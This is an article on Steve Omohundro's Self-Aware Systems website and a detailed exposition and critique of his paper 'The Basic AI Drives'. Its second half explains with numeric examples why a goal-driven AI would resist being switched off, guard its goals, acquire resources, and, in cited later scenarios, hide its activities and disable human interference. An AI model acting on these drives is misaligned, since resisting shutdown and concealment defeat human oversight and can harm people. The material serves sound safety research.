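# Self-Aware Systems: Steve Omohundro's Website and "The Basic AI Drives"

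## The website, its author and its posting record

Self-Aware Systems is the website where the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published his papers, talks and commentary on advanced artificial intelligence from October 2007 to August 2016. It shares its name with the organisation he ran in Palo Alto, California, first as a company and later as a think tank. Most of the site is about AI systems that pursue goals, especially those that can improve themselves, and how to build them so that they do no harm. The best-known item is "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), a conference paper in which Omohundro argued that almost any capable goal-seeking system will protect itself and its goals, and gather resources, unless its designers prevent it.

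Omohundro stopped adding to the site in 2016 but has continued with the same subject elsewhere. The pages were still online in 2026.

### Physics, programming languages and machine learning

Omohundro studied physics and mathematics at Stanford and earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. *Scientific Contributions*, his annotated list of publications, includes his 560-page book *Geometric Perturbation Theory in Physics* (1986), on the geometry behind the approximation methods physicists use when they cannot solve a system exactly. He then moved to Thinking Machines, which built computers with large numbers of processors working in parallel. There he and Cliff Lasser designed StarLisp, a programming language for the company's Connection Machine.

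In *Next Big Future Interview*, Omohundro (2011) recalled learning from two founders of AI with opposite styles. He took John McCarthy's classes on proving programs correct and worked with Marvin Minsky at Thinking Machines. McCarthy wanted exact logical representations, while Minsky explored neural models, self-organisation and learning. Omohundro called his own work a synthesis of the two, but his safety proposals have stayed closer to McCarthy's approach because they rely on mathematical proof.

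He then taught computer science at the University of Illinois, where he co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research. He was one of the seven original developers of the mathematics program Mathematica and wrote its three-dimensional graphics. At the International Computer Science Institute, he led the team behind Sather, a programming language meant to be as efficient as C but safer and easier to use. At the NEC Research Institute, he helped build PicHunter, an image search system that used people's choices to predict which picture they wanted.

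Much of Omohundro's machine learning research dealt with finding simple structure in complicated data. In lip reading, for example, a mouth can take many shapes, but those that occur in speech form a much smaller, smoothly varying family, which mathematicians call a manifold. Omohundro and Chris Bregler wrote programs that learned this family from examples and used it to recognise speech. The biography on Self-Aware Systems credits him with having "invented manifold learning" and designed "the fastest and safest object-oriented language". His publications confirm that he worked on both subjects early and at length, but the superlatives are his own.

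### From faulty software to self-improving AI

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, began his account of how he came to self-improving AI with software failures. An Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million blew up 40 seconds after takeoff in 1996 because its flight software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. A faulty dose calculation exposed 28 cancer patients in Panama to too much radiation, and eight of them died. The North American blackout of 2003, which cut off 50 million people, stemmed from a race condition, a fault that appears only when parallel processes run in an unlucky order. Human programming was also slow. By a standard estimating formula, a million lines of code would take about 5,600 person-months, or roughly nine working lines per programmer per day.

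He had met the problem himself with pSather, the parallel version of his own language. It depended on a snippet of about 30 lines of code, which fifteen researchers and graduate students examined for about six months before anyone noticed a race condition. He said this convinced him that people should not be the ones to determine when code is correct, and he concluded that "software should not be written by people!"

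He instead wanted software synthesis, in which a program writes the code. The user supplies an exact statement of the problem, the probabilities of the different cases that will arise, and a description of the hardware. The synthesiser returns code that provably solves the problem and runs as fast as possible on average. It must choose algorithms and data structures before the data arrives, so it has to weigh uncertain outcomes. Omohundro borrowed economists' theory of rational choice for this.

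A synthesiser of this kind can also work on itself if it has a model of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. Omohundro called this a self-improving system. He told the Stanford audience that none existed yet, but that at least five groups, including his own, were working towards one.

Omohundro's safety worry came out of this same engineering plan, so he was warning about a technology he was trying to build. A computer architect would naturally give such a system the goal of maximising its performance. Omohundro thought this "extremely dangerous", because a system with only that goal has no reason to avoid harming others or taking their resources.

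### The basic vocabulary

The theory he borrowed goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It keeps what an agent wants separate from what it believes. The wants go into a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how desirable it is to the system. The beliefs are probabilities: how likely each outcome is if the system takes a given action. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected utility of an action *a*:

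EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

A rational agent, in the economist's sense that Omohundro uses, always chooses the action with the highest expected utility and then updates its beliefs based on what happens. For example, a chess program that counts one point of utility for each win would choose a plan with an even chance of ten wins or none, which has an expected utility of 5, over a plan that guarantees four wins. Omohundro readily granted that humans don't fit this description well, but he expected self-improving machines to fit it much better.

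An instrumental goal is one pursued only because it helps achieve another goal. In a 2012 article on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagined a chess robot that learns that money buys chess books, computer time and electricity. The robot does not value money for itself, but it now has a reason to acquire some. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that arises this way across a wide range of goals and persists unless something explicitly counteracts it.

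The other half of his work includes formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program or device meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. In "Logic for Safety", a July 2015 post on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro argued that any decent programmer already has an argument for why a program will work, and that a correct argument can always be put into logic and checked by machine. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that some statements and some properties of programs cannot be proved. Omohundro answered that these are odd constructions that no engineer would want to use.

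### From company to think tank

The first posts on the site present Self-Aware Systems as a business. In September 2007 Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference of about 1,000 people. He sat on the advisory board of its organiser, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the transcript on the site, he told the audience that "my company" was working on self-improving AI, and then declined to go into its design.

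Self-Aware Systems was also the name of a firm through which Omohundro advised individuals and organisations on change, using methods such as Non-Violent Communication, according to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who interviewed him in April 2011. That summer Omohundro signed his talk abstracts as president of another company, Omai Systems, which planned to license AI technology, including "programs that write programs".

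By January 2012 he was again signing as president of Self-Aware Systems, in an article for the Australian magazine *Issues*. He wrote that existing software manipulates bits without understanding the information they carry, so it cannot detect and repair its own bugs and security holes. Self-Aware Systems was developing a new kind of software that "acts directly on meaning". He expected it to be used for searching, simulation, decision making and design.

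The home page mentions no such product. Under the heading Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Intelligent Technologies*, it describes the organisation as a think tank in Palo Alto that aims to ensure intelligent technologies are "beneficial for humanity". A case for careful design and a reading list follow. The software project seems to have moved to a newer company, Possibility Research. Edge, an online salon to which Omohundro contributed essays, lists him as president of both. In his own biography, he describes Possibility Research's task as finding new foundations for AI in "precise mathematical semantics", which is close to the 2012 plan for software that works on meaning. He describes Self-Aware Systems as the organisation working to benefit humanity.

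### Seventy-one posts

Self-Aware Systems has a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines. It includes 71 posts, dated from 1 October 2007 to 17 August 2016. A sitemap covers only pages that still exist, so the count excludes any posts that Omohundro deleted.

| Year | Posts | What went up |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6 | The first papers and talk transcripts |
| 2008 | 1 | A link to an interview |
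| 2009 | 9 | Talks, a panel and an interview, five of the posts on 18 February |
| 2010 | 1 | A talk on complexity and cooperation |
| 2011 | 8 | Interviews and talks, five of the posts on 29 July |
| 2012 | 8 | Two articles, new talks, and recordings from 1987 and 1992 |
| 2013 | 9 | Eight posts on 26 February, among them a paper on autonomous technology |
| 2014 | 10 | Talks at Stanford and Xerox PARC, radio appearances |
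| 2015 | 14 | Talks on smart contracts, short essays on proof and on automation |
| 2016 | 5 | Two talks, two short essays and a set of older transcripts |

Omohundro often posted in batches, and the dates of his posts are a poor guide to when he did the work. Omohundro (2009), in *SIAI Interview with Steve Omohundro*, linked to a conversation recorded sixteen months earlier. The only post from 2008 is Self-Aware Systems' *Interview on Future Blogger* (2008), a notice of a few lines, although "The Basic AI Drives" came out that year. The paper already had a post dated 30 November 2007 (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), which Omohundro later updated with a version revised in January 2008 and the details of the published proceedings.

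The papers are few but contain most of the argument. The transcripts are longer and easier to read. A volunteer, Drew Reynolds, produced several of them by filming the talks and writing them out with the slides in place. Interviews range from a bare link to a full reprint. Many of the later posts are event notices with an abstract and sometimes slides, and are now useful mostly as a record of where Omohundro spoke.

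The short essays are more varied, and some need checking against their sources. In an August 2015 essay, Omohundro estimated the total economic impact of AI and robotics. He took five technologies from a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, including 3D printing and the internet of things, and added up their estimated annual impact in 2025, which came to between $10 trillion and $19.9 trillion. He then assumed steady growth from zero over ten years, which gave a total of $50 trillion to $99.5 trillion, and used the low end. The essay explains his calculation, but the site's home page says "McKinsey predicts" the $50 trillion, and the last post on the site also attributes the figure to McKinsey.

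### After August 2016

That last post announces a talk on "AI and Human Safety" to the Million AI Startups group. It lists six recent events as reasons for caution, including three crashes of Teslas on autopilot and the loss of $56 million through a bug in a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically.

The author page and the home page have later dates. The author page last changed on 15 January 2021, and the sitemap gives the home page the same time to the second. The home page's date may therefore only reflect the edit to the author page, since the newest talk on the home page's reading list is from March 2015. The author page's text is clearly later. It describes Omohundro as a research scientist at Facebook and refers to Self-Aware Systems in the past tense, as an organisation that "worked to make intelligent technologies beneficial for humanity". MIRI's staff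 and adviser pages are out of date, and MIRI's *Steve Omohundro* still lists him as president of Self-Aware Systems.

Omohundro did not announce a closure in any of the 71 titles, and he has given no public reason for the lapse. By then he had kept a second website under his own name for some years, and he often posted the same notice on both, as he did with the talk of August 2016. After that date he posted only on the personal site, adding more than forty posts on a wider range of subjects. In 2020, for instance, he wrote about "personal AI", meaning software agents that act for an individual owner in dealings with companies and governments. His final post there, from May 2023, returns to the older theme with a short video on using mathematical proof to keep advanced AI safe.

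Since then his work has appeared mainly in papers, talks and interviews. In October 2023 he discussed a paper on provably safe systems, which he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark, on *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, where Tegmark is president. The current biography on his personal site, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, lists his time at Meta, Facebook's parent company, as past. He is now founder and chief executive of Beneficial AI Research, a organisation whose stated purpose, to ensure that AI is "safe and beneficial for humanity", has nearly the same wording as the old think tank's.

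## The argument of "The Basic AI Drives", step by step

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI with a harmless goal will not necessarily be harmless. The argument starts with a system that can change its own software and ends, step by step, with one that resists shutdown and takes other people's resources, although nobody gave it either aim. Omohundro posted the paper in November 2007 and presented it in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks people can. The talk covers the whole argument in ten minutes, and Omohundro (2009) later published a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk*.

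In the talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He often writes that such systems "want" things, but the argument depends only on whether an action raises the system's expected utility.

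### From self-improvement to rationality

A chess program that finds a faster search method plays better in every later game. Few other actions help for so long, so a system that can alter its own code or hardware has a strong reason to do so. But a change that slightly shifts the program's goal also lasts, and all its later play then serves the wrong goal. Omohundro concluded that such a system would first study itself closely. It would also state its goals explicitly, so that later versions, which will make their own changes, keep serving them.

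Omohundro thought that trying to forbid self-improvement was hopeless, because an operating-system barrier would be one more problem for the system to solve. If designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the improved computation, or add a layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and mentioned the $8 billion human self-improvement industry. This step assumes that the system has a goal that reaches far into the future. A program whose only goal is to sort one list by noon gains nothing from a redesign that would only help next year.

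Goals can also conflict. A robot that should play both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a utility function specifies that trade-off. Omohundro expected advanced systems to end up with a utility function because a system without one can lose resources and gain nothing. His example is someone with circular preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose each move costs $10. Starting in Chicago, this person pays $10 to move to New York, $10 more to move to Memphis, and another $10 to return to Chicago. They have spent $30 to end up where they started, and because they still prefer New York to Chicago, the cycle can repeat.

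Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, had already given a fuller version in an appendix, which also covers gambles. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, explained the part on gambles. Suppose a system values one prize at $100 and another at nothing, but values a coin toss between them at $60. A bookmaker sells it the toss for $60, then buys back whatever it wins at the system's own valuation, which averages $50. The system loses an average of $10 a round. It can avoid such losses only by valuing every gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, which amounts to maximising expected utility. Smith admired the proof because it seemed to need hardly any axioms beyond the wish to avoid exploitation. But he noted that it assumes something like money, which agents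 will pay to reach better states.

Markets and natural selection put the same pressure on people and animals, but only over weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting. A self-improving system could look for all its weaknesses in advance and fix those that didn't require too many resources.

### The formula for rational action

Omohundro, in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, and the posts that went up with it in February 2013, wrote rational action out as a formula. Time runs in steps from 1 to N. At each step t the system receives a sensation S(t) and takes an action A(t). The utility function U scores whole sequences of sensations, and P gives the probability of each sequence for a given series of actions. The rational action at step t is

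A(t) = argmax Σ U(S(1), …, S(N)) × P(S(1), …, S(N) | A(1), …, A(N)).

The sum covers every possible sequence of future sensations, from S(t+1) to S(N), and "argmax" picks the action that makes the sum largest. The actions before t have already happened, and the formula assumes the system will choose its later actions by the same rule.

The calculation is far too long to carry out. For a life of N steps, with S possible sensations and A possible actions at each step, a direct computation takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. If all three numbers are 10, that is 10²¹ operations, which would take a computer doing a billion operations a second more than 30,000 years.

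Real systems can therefore only approximate rationality, so Omohundro had to show that they would still have the drives. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a book chapter from Self-Aware Systems, he imagined a fully rational designer who picks the best program that will fit on limited hardware. With almost no computation, the best program repeats a single action forever. With a little more, it responds directly to what it senses. As the hardware grows, learning, deliberation and finally self-improvement become worthwhile. He concluded that the powerful systems still show all the drives, and that the weaker ones have a reason to gather resources until they can act on their drives.

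He also pointed to insects, which avoid predators by pre-programmed reflexes. This example doesn't fully support his argument, because evolution supplied those reflexes, just as a designer supplies the behavior of the simplest programs. A designer who wants the off switch to work would leave out any reflex that prevents its use.

In the 2013 posts, Omohundro adds the more ordinary argument that machines will be rational because engineers will build them that way. His example is Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, so a cheap rocket heading for an empty field is not worth stopping. The control system has to weigh expected harm against expected cost, and because lives are at stake, its designers will make it do so as consistently as they can.

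### Guarding the goal and the score

A system that judges its options by its current utility function will nearly always reject a change to that function. Omohundro imagined an arsonist who persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against what it had valued. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave a milder case in which a chess robot resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

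The system also needs to protect its measure of its own success. A chess robot might count its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its utility function rewards a high count, the quickest plan is to raise the count without playing. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and refused food. Omohundro answered that the problem disappears if the utility function refers to what should happen in the world. The robot then gains nothing from a false count and has a reason to prevent one.

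The result therefore depends on how well designers write the goal. Omohundro's 2013 formula scores sequences of sensations, so a system that followed it literally could do just as well with faked sensations as with real wins. In his 2012 chapter, he mentions scoring states of the environment instead, which is closer to what his answer requires.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored somewhere. One is a utility function that refers to itself. If it rewards the time during which the stored function is zero, the best plan is to overwrite the function with zero. Another is a function that takes up enough resources to store that the system gains by deleting the parts it never expects to use. He thought these two cases unlikely in practice.

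The remaining exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman and found more interesting, concerns threats. Suppose a rival can seize some of the chess robot's computers, and the robot would then play less chess if it retaliated than if it did nothing. The rival can work this out, so it will ignore any threat of retaliation. If the robot adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets the rival inspect it, the threat becomes believable and may deter the attack. The robot makes this change because it serves its original goal of playing chess.

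Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) expanded on this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argued that an AGI would usually rewrite its goals if the old goals favour the change, the AGI cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. In one example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has visibly made any share below $80 unbearable to itself will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. In another, a paperclip-making AGI fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes. Because its goals have really changed, it does not turn on them when it later becomes strong enough.

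How much an AGI rewrites its goals depends on how strong it is compared with the agents around it. An AGI much stronger than everyone else doesn't need to impress them, so it keeps its goals. When many equally strong AGIs are barely surviving, each gains a little by shifting more weight from its original goal to being a reliable ally or a frightening enemy. Unless they can agree on a limit, these shifts leave almost nothing of their original goals.

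The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Häggström (2020) announced the published version under a title that specifies the "strong" thesis, that such pairings are possible in any environment. The examples don't count against the weaker thesis, that each pairing is possible in some suitable environment. They also qualify Omohundro's step in a worrying way, because goal preservation is most secure in the AGI that has least to fear from others, which is also the one that people would find hardest to correct.

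### Unplugging the chess robot

Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. Omohundro asked what that would mean for a robot whose utility function counts only chess. Some invented numbers show the reasoning. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more games. Left on, it will play 1,000. Resisting costs it the equivalent of 10 games and succeeds half the time. The expected utility of resisting is then

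0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 490,

against 0 for letting the person pull the plug. The robot resists, although nobody built in an instinct for survival.

If the designers subtract 600 from the robot's utility whenever it resists, resisting is worth 490 − 600 = −110. That is worse than 0, so the robot accepts the unplugging. This penalty is an example of what Omohundro meant by "unless explicitly counteracted". But 600 is no longer enough if the robot comes to expect 10,000 more games, because resisting is then worth 4,990 before the penalty. The penalty must also cover every form of resistance. A robot that would lose 600 for pushing a hand away from the plug might lose nothing for having fitted a spare battery the week before.

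Without any such term, if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, stopping that person permanently becomes a useful subgoal, and nothing in a pure chess goal counts against murder. Omohundro also expected self-protective systems to back up their data, harden their bodies and spread copies of themselves across different places. Each copy would still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other copy's.

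The 2013 post describes conditions under which a system would give up part of its goals to save the rest. A very poor system might accept payment from a marketer to make promoting products one of its goals. A defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding terms to avoid confinement.

### Resources and efficiency

Almost every goal requires space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Having more of them rarely hurts, since a system can leave the surplus unused. This gives the chess robot a reason to acquire money, for example. Acquiring resources early is better because the system has them for longer and can keep others from getting them. Omohundro extended this reasoning to space exploration, since most resources are not on Earth.

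The argument explains why a system would acquire resources, but how it does so depends on its other goals and its circumstances. Trade, theft and new solar technology all bring in resources. A robot whose only goal is chess would rank these methods only by how much chess they make possible, so it would find robbing a bank acceptable if it could get away with it.

Efficiency lets a system do more with what it already has. An improvement takes resources once and then brings benefits for as long as the system runs. Omohundro added a "resource balance principle", which says that the last unit of a resource should contribute equally wherever the system uses it. If another hour of computing on openings would win three more games and another hour on endgames would win one, the robot should move time to openings until the gains are equal. He applied the same principle to choosing which memories to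 store and which theorems to keep.

### How the list changed

Omohundro regrouped the drives several times.

| Version | Drives |
|---|---|
| 2007 paper | Efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, creativity |
| 2008 paper | Self-modelling and self-improvement; clear goals and rationality; protection of the utility function and its measurement; self-protection; acquisition and efficient use of resources |
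| 2012 chapter | Self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency, creativity |
| 2013 post | Self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency, self-improvement |

By 2013, creativity, the search for new ways to turn resources into utility, was no longer a separate drive. Goal protection had become a form of self-protection, and the 2013 post does not discuss wireheading. The larger change is in the order of the argument. In the 2008 version, self-improvement comes first and makes systems rational. In 2013 Omohundro starts with a system that is already rational because engineers had reasons to build it that way, and self-improvement follows as one of its drives. The later version relies less on the exploitability argument, which has turned out to be the most disputed step.

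### Does exploitability force a utility function?

Bales summarises that step in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Someone can always offer an agent that does not maximise expected utility a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Sophisticated systems are unlikely to be open to such exploitation, because it would interfere with their acting competently, so they are likely to maximise expected utility.

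In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley denied that any theorem establishes the opening claim. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they meet four axioms. The theorem does not mention exploitation. One of the axioms is completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley argued that Omohundro overlooked this axiom in his 2007 appendix, and so overlooked the possibility that an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is exactly indifferent between them.

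His example of a gap involves a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. Such a person could lose money by trading the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. They can prevent this with a policy of never accepting something worse than an option they already turned down. The policy blocks the second trade and never requires them to act against a preference. So an agent can avoid exploitation without a utility function.

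A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result that derives some form of consistency from the absence of some form of self-defeating behaviour. Such theorems do exist, and Thornley accepts that agents with circular preferences can be exploited, so the Memphis example remains valid. But avoiding circular preferences does not imply having a single number for every outcome, and the unplugging calculation uses such numbers. A robot with a gap between being off and playing 1,000 more games would have no clear reason to give up 10 games to stay on.

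The debate has continued, and LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* index page lists posts on both sides. In one of them, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah argues that a separate argument has to show why an AI would pursue goals at all. The Iron Dome argument is of that kind, since it concerns what engineers choose to build.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, had earlier accepted that irrational agents are exploitable but gave four reasons to doubt that this would drive them to change. Full rationality takes too much computation, so the benefits are only partial. An agent without a utility function might fear that adopting one would make it lose values it had failed to write down. An agent may tolerate small losses, just as people buy extended warranties but do not lose money the same way forever. And a group of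 agents may all agree to forgo full rationality to stay cohesive. They also noted that a complicated enough utility function will fit any series of decisions, so knowing only that an agent has one does not help predict whether it will seek power.

They concluded that Omohundro had given strong evidence that a generic AI could develop the drives. Showing that it very probably would develop them requires further assumptions, including that its goals are fairly simple and that it would seek power in ways that harm people. They still thought the model was useful, even if it was idealised, as supply and demand curves are, because designers could explain how and why their own systems would depart from it.

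### Can a chess program have goals outside chess?

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, disputes the chess example. It argues that people define the space a chess program searches, that this space contains only chess moves, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside it. More computing power lets the program search the space more thoroughly, but the space contains no plans to rob a bank or avoid being unplugged.

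This objection is correct for an ordinary chess engine, and Omohundro invited it by moving so quickly from chess programs to chess robots. But his argument does contain the missing condition, since he told the Memphis audience that the system must have some ability to model the future effects of its actions. The Utrecht post also concedes the case he cares about, accepting that if the search space includes actions beyond the game, the algorithm can be expected to find the strategies he described. It adds that nobody who teaches chess to an armed drone should be surprised when it kills its opponent. The post dismisses this case as begging the question, but the two sides then disagree mainly about which machines people will build. The objection does not cover a system that can run programs, send messages or spend money.

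Omohundro answered critics in a January 2016 post on Self-Aware Systems, before Thornley's post and the Utrecht one. He summarized the paper in one sentence, saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this and could explain it to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others had told him that the argument applied only to evolved systems, or emotional ones, or ones built on logic. He replied that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria, unless its goal is one of a few "perverse" ones, such as turning itself off.

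The sentence contains no utility function and no theorem, so it avoids much of the dispute about coherence. It also proves less than Omohundro set out to prove in the 2008 paper. It shows that any system has a reason to protect itself if it has a lasting goal and can see that shutdown would frustrate that goal. It does not show that advanced AI systems will meet those conditions, or how this reason weighs against their other goals. Omohundro wrote that the subject still needed "a rigorous science of the behavior of goal-driven systems", and he named a recent formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a good start.

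## How the argument spread and how it has been tested

Omohundro told his Memphis audience that he had already added to the paper because of comments, particularly from Carl Shulman. Two years later, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), a report for what is now MIRI, Shulman asked what the drives imply for an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it.

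Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, and it also has less reason to start one, because cooperation may bring it much of what it could get by force. Suppose, for illustration, that victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat 0 and peaceful trade 60. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the AI's demands are so modest that trade is worth 95, the chance must be above 95%. Shulman suggested that if people cannot make AI robustly safe, they might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands they can easily meet. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it gets from victory. None of this helps much against an AI that is certain to win.

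### Bostrom's version

Most later critics work from Bostrom's wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom called Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and kept the central idea, but renamed it "instrumental convergence". He argued that some instrumental goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with almost everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

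| Omohundro (2008) | Bostrom (2012) |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| Self-modelling and self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |
| Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |
| Clear goals and rationality | Partly under cognitive enhancement |
| Protecting the measure of success | Not listed |

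Bostrom starts with agents that are already good at finding ways to achieve their goals, so he doesn't need to show that exploitation would force them to become rational. His version therefore avoids much of the dispute over coherence theorems. He also played down a related argument, that a clever bookmaker can exploit anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by being inconsistent.

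He also added the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. It implies that greater intelligence would not by itself replace a bad goal with a better one. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom attached exceptions to each item on his list. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal, so he considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival. Extra intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

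Bostrom thought the case for unlimited resource acquisition was strongest for an agent without serious rivals. Even an AI that only had to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if it had no better use for them. The case is much less clear among agents of similar power, and a latecomer might find that others have already taken everything. This fits Shulman's analysis. But Bostrom also warned against relying on an AI's reasons to cooperate, because those reasons depend on its situation. An AI calculating the digits of pi might work peacefully with people until it expected to calculate more digits without them.

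### Newspapers, critics and current warnings

James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) brought Omohundro's work to general readers, and Self-Aware Systems mentioned the book in Omohundro's later speaker biographies. In 2014 the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published Omohundro's article "Autonomous technology and the greater human good". Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, promoted the article with a Cision press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which warned that a computer beaten at chess "could be a very sore loser" and compared the danger to a *Terminator* film.

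The joke gets the argument wrong, since the argument doesn't involve resentment. Further down, though, the release quotes Omohundro's passage on unplugging and reports his view that most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour. It closes with his proposal to develop provably safe systems first.

*Godseed* (2014) complained that writers on AI catastrophe had exaggerated Omohundro's conclusions. It objected that an AI need not be an agent, that agents need not be fully autonomous, and that his analysis does not apply to every design. Omohundro could accept most of this, because he was writing about systems that pursue goals. *Godseed* also credited him with Bostrom's example of an AI that maximises paperclips, so at least one critic was already treating the two men's arguments as one.

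General journalism later led some readers to the original paper. One of them, who wrote the 2018 post for Responsible Intelligent Systems, found it through a Vox article about the dangers of AI.

Recent warnings rest on the same reasoning. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI would have reason to remove people's ability to interfere with it, for instance by making sure they could not detonate nuclear weapons near its infrastructure. It would also have reason to stop anyone, including its own developer, from building a competing AI, and to hide its activities until it was safe from intervention. This scenario concerns an AI that can expect to win, and Shulman's reasons for cooperation are weakest in that case.

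*The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Omohundro's definition of a drive and his opening lines about the chess robot. It argues that an AI's final goal matters less for safety than how well the AI can model its surroundings, including the people who control it, so two systems with the same goal can pose very different risks. An AI competent enough to recognise that people could stop it has a reason to remove that threat, even when its goal is harmless.

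*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also traces current scenarios to Omohundro, but disputes their assumption that an agent would have one overriding goal. Evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. They make compromises and sometimes choose at random, and the paper predicts that truly intelligent AI will be similarly flexible. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would sacrifice everything to one aim, but a weaker reason to doubt the drives themselves, since an agent with several competing goals still can't pursue any of them once someone switches it off.

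### A case study in AI prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the 2008 paper as one of a series of famous AI predictions. *AI prediction case study 5* classifies it under "issues and metastatements", here a general claim about how AI designs will behave, and lists its methods as philosophical argument and expert judgement. They pointed out that Omohundro was an expert in mathematics and machine learning but not in philosophy.

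Armstrong and his co-authors tested the claim by treating people as possible counterexamples. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, then a tendency found in nearly all AIs should also be common in humans. But many people turn down high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational or give up mental ability for other pleasures. Omohundro's claim therefore requires the further assumption that either AIs will have different motivations from a large part of humanity, or ordinary people would develop the drives if something made them superintelligent. Armstrong and his co-authors found this plausible but saw no evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

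Readers on the forum where Armstrong posted the study were not convinced by the test. One replied that giving up some rationality for pleasure just trades an instrumental good for a final one, much as people who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti had a reason to save. Another argued that people have short working lives and discount the future steeply, so learning benefits them less than it would an AI. Both replies are reasonable, so the human evidence is fairly weak in either direction.

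The study rated the weak claim, that generic AIs could develop the drives, as almost certainly true. The stronger claim, that they very likely would, assumes among other things that AIs would have the drives strongly enough to sacrifice anything else to them. The study also counted the poor quality of the objections as some evidence for the thesis, because critics kept proposing easy solutions that turned out to be flawed. That was fair in 2013, but it is weaker evidence now that philosophers have produced more careful objections.

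### An agent with no interest in a region

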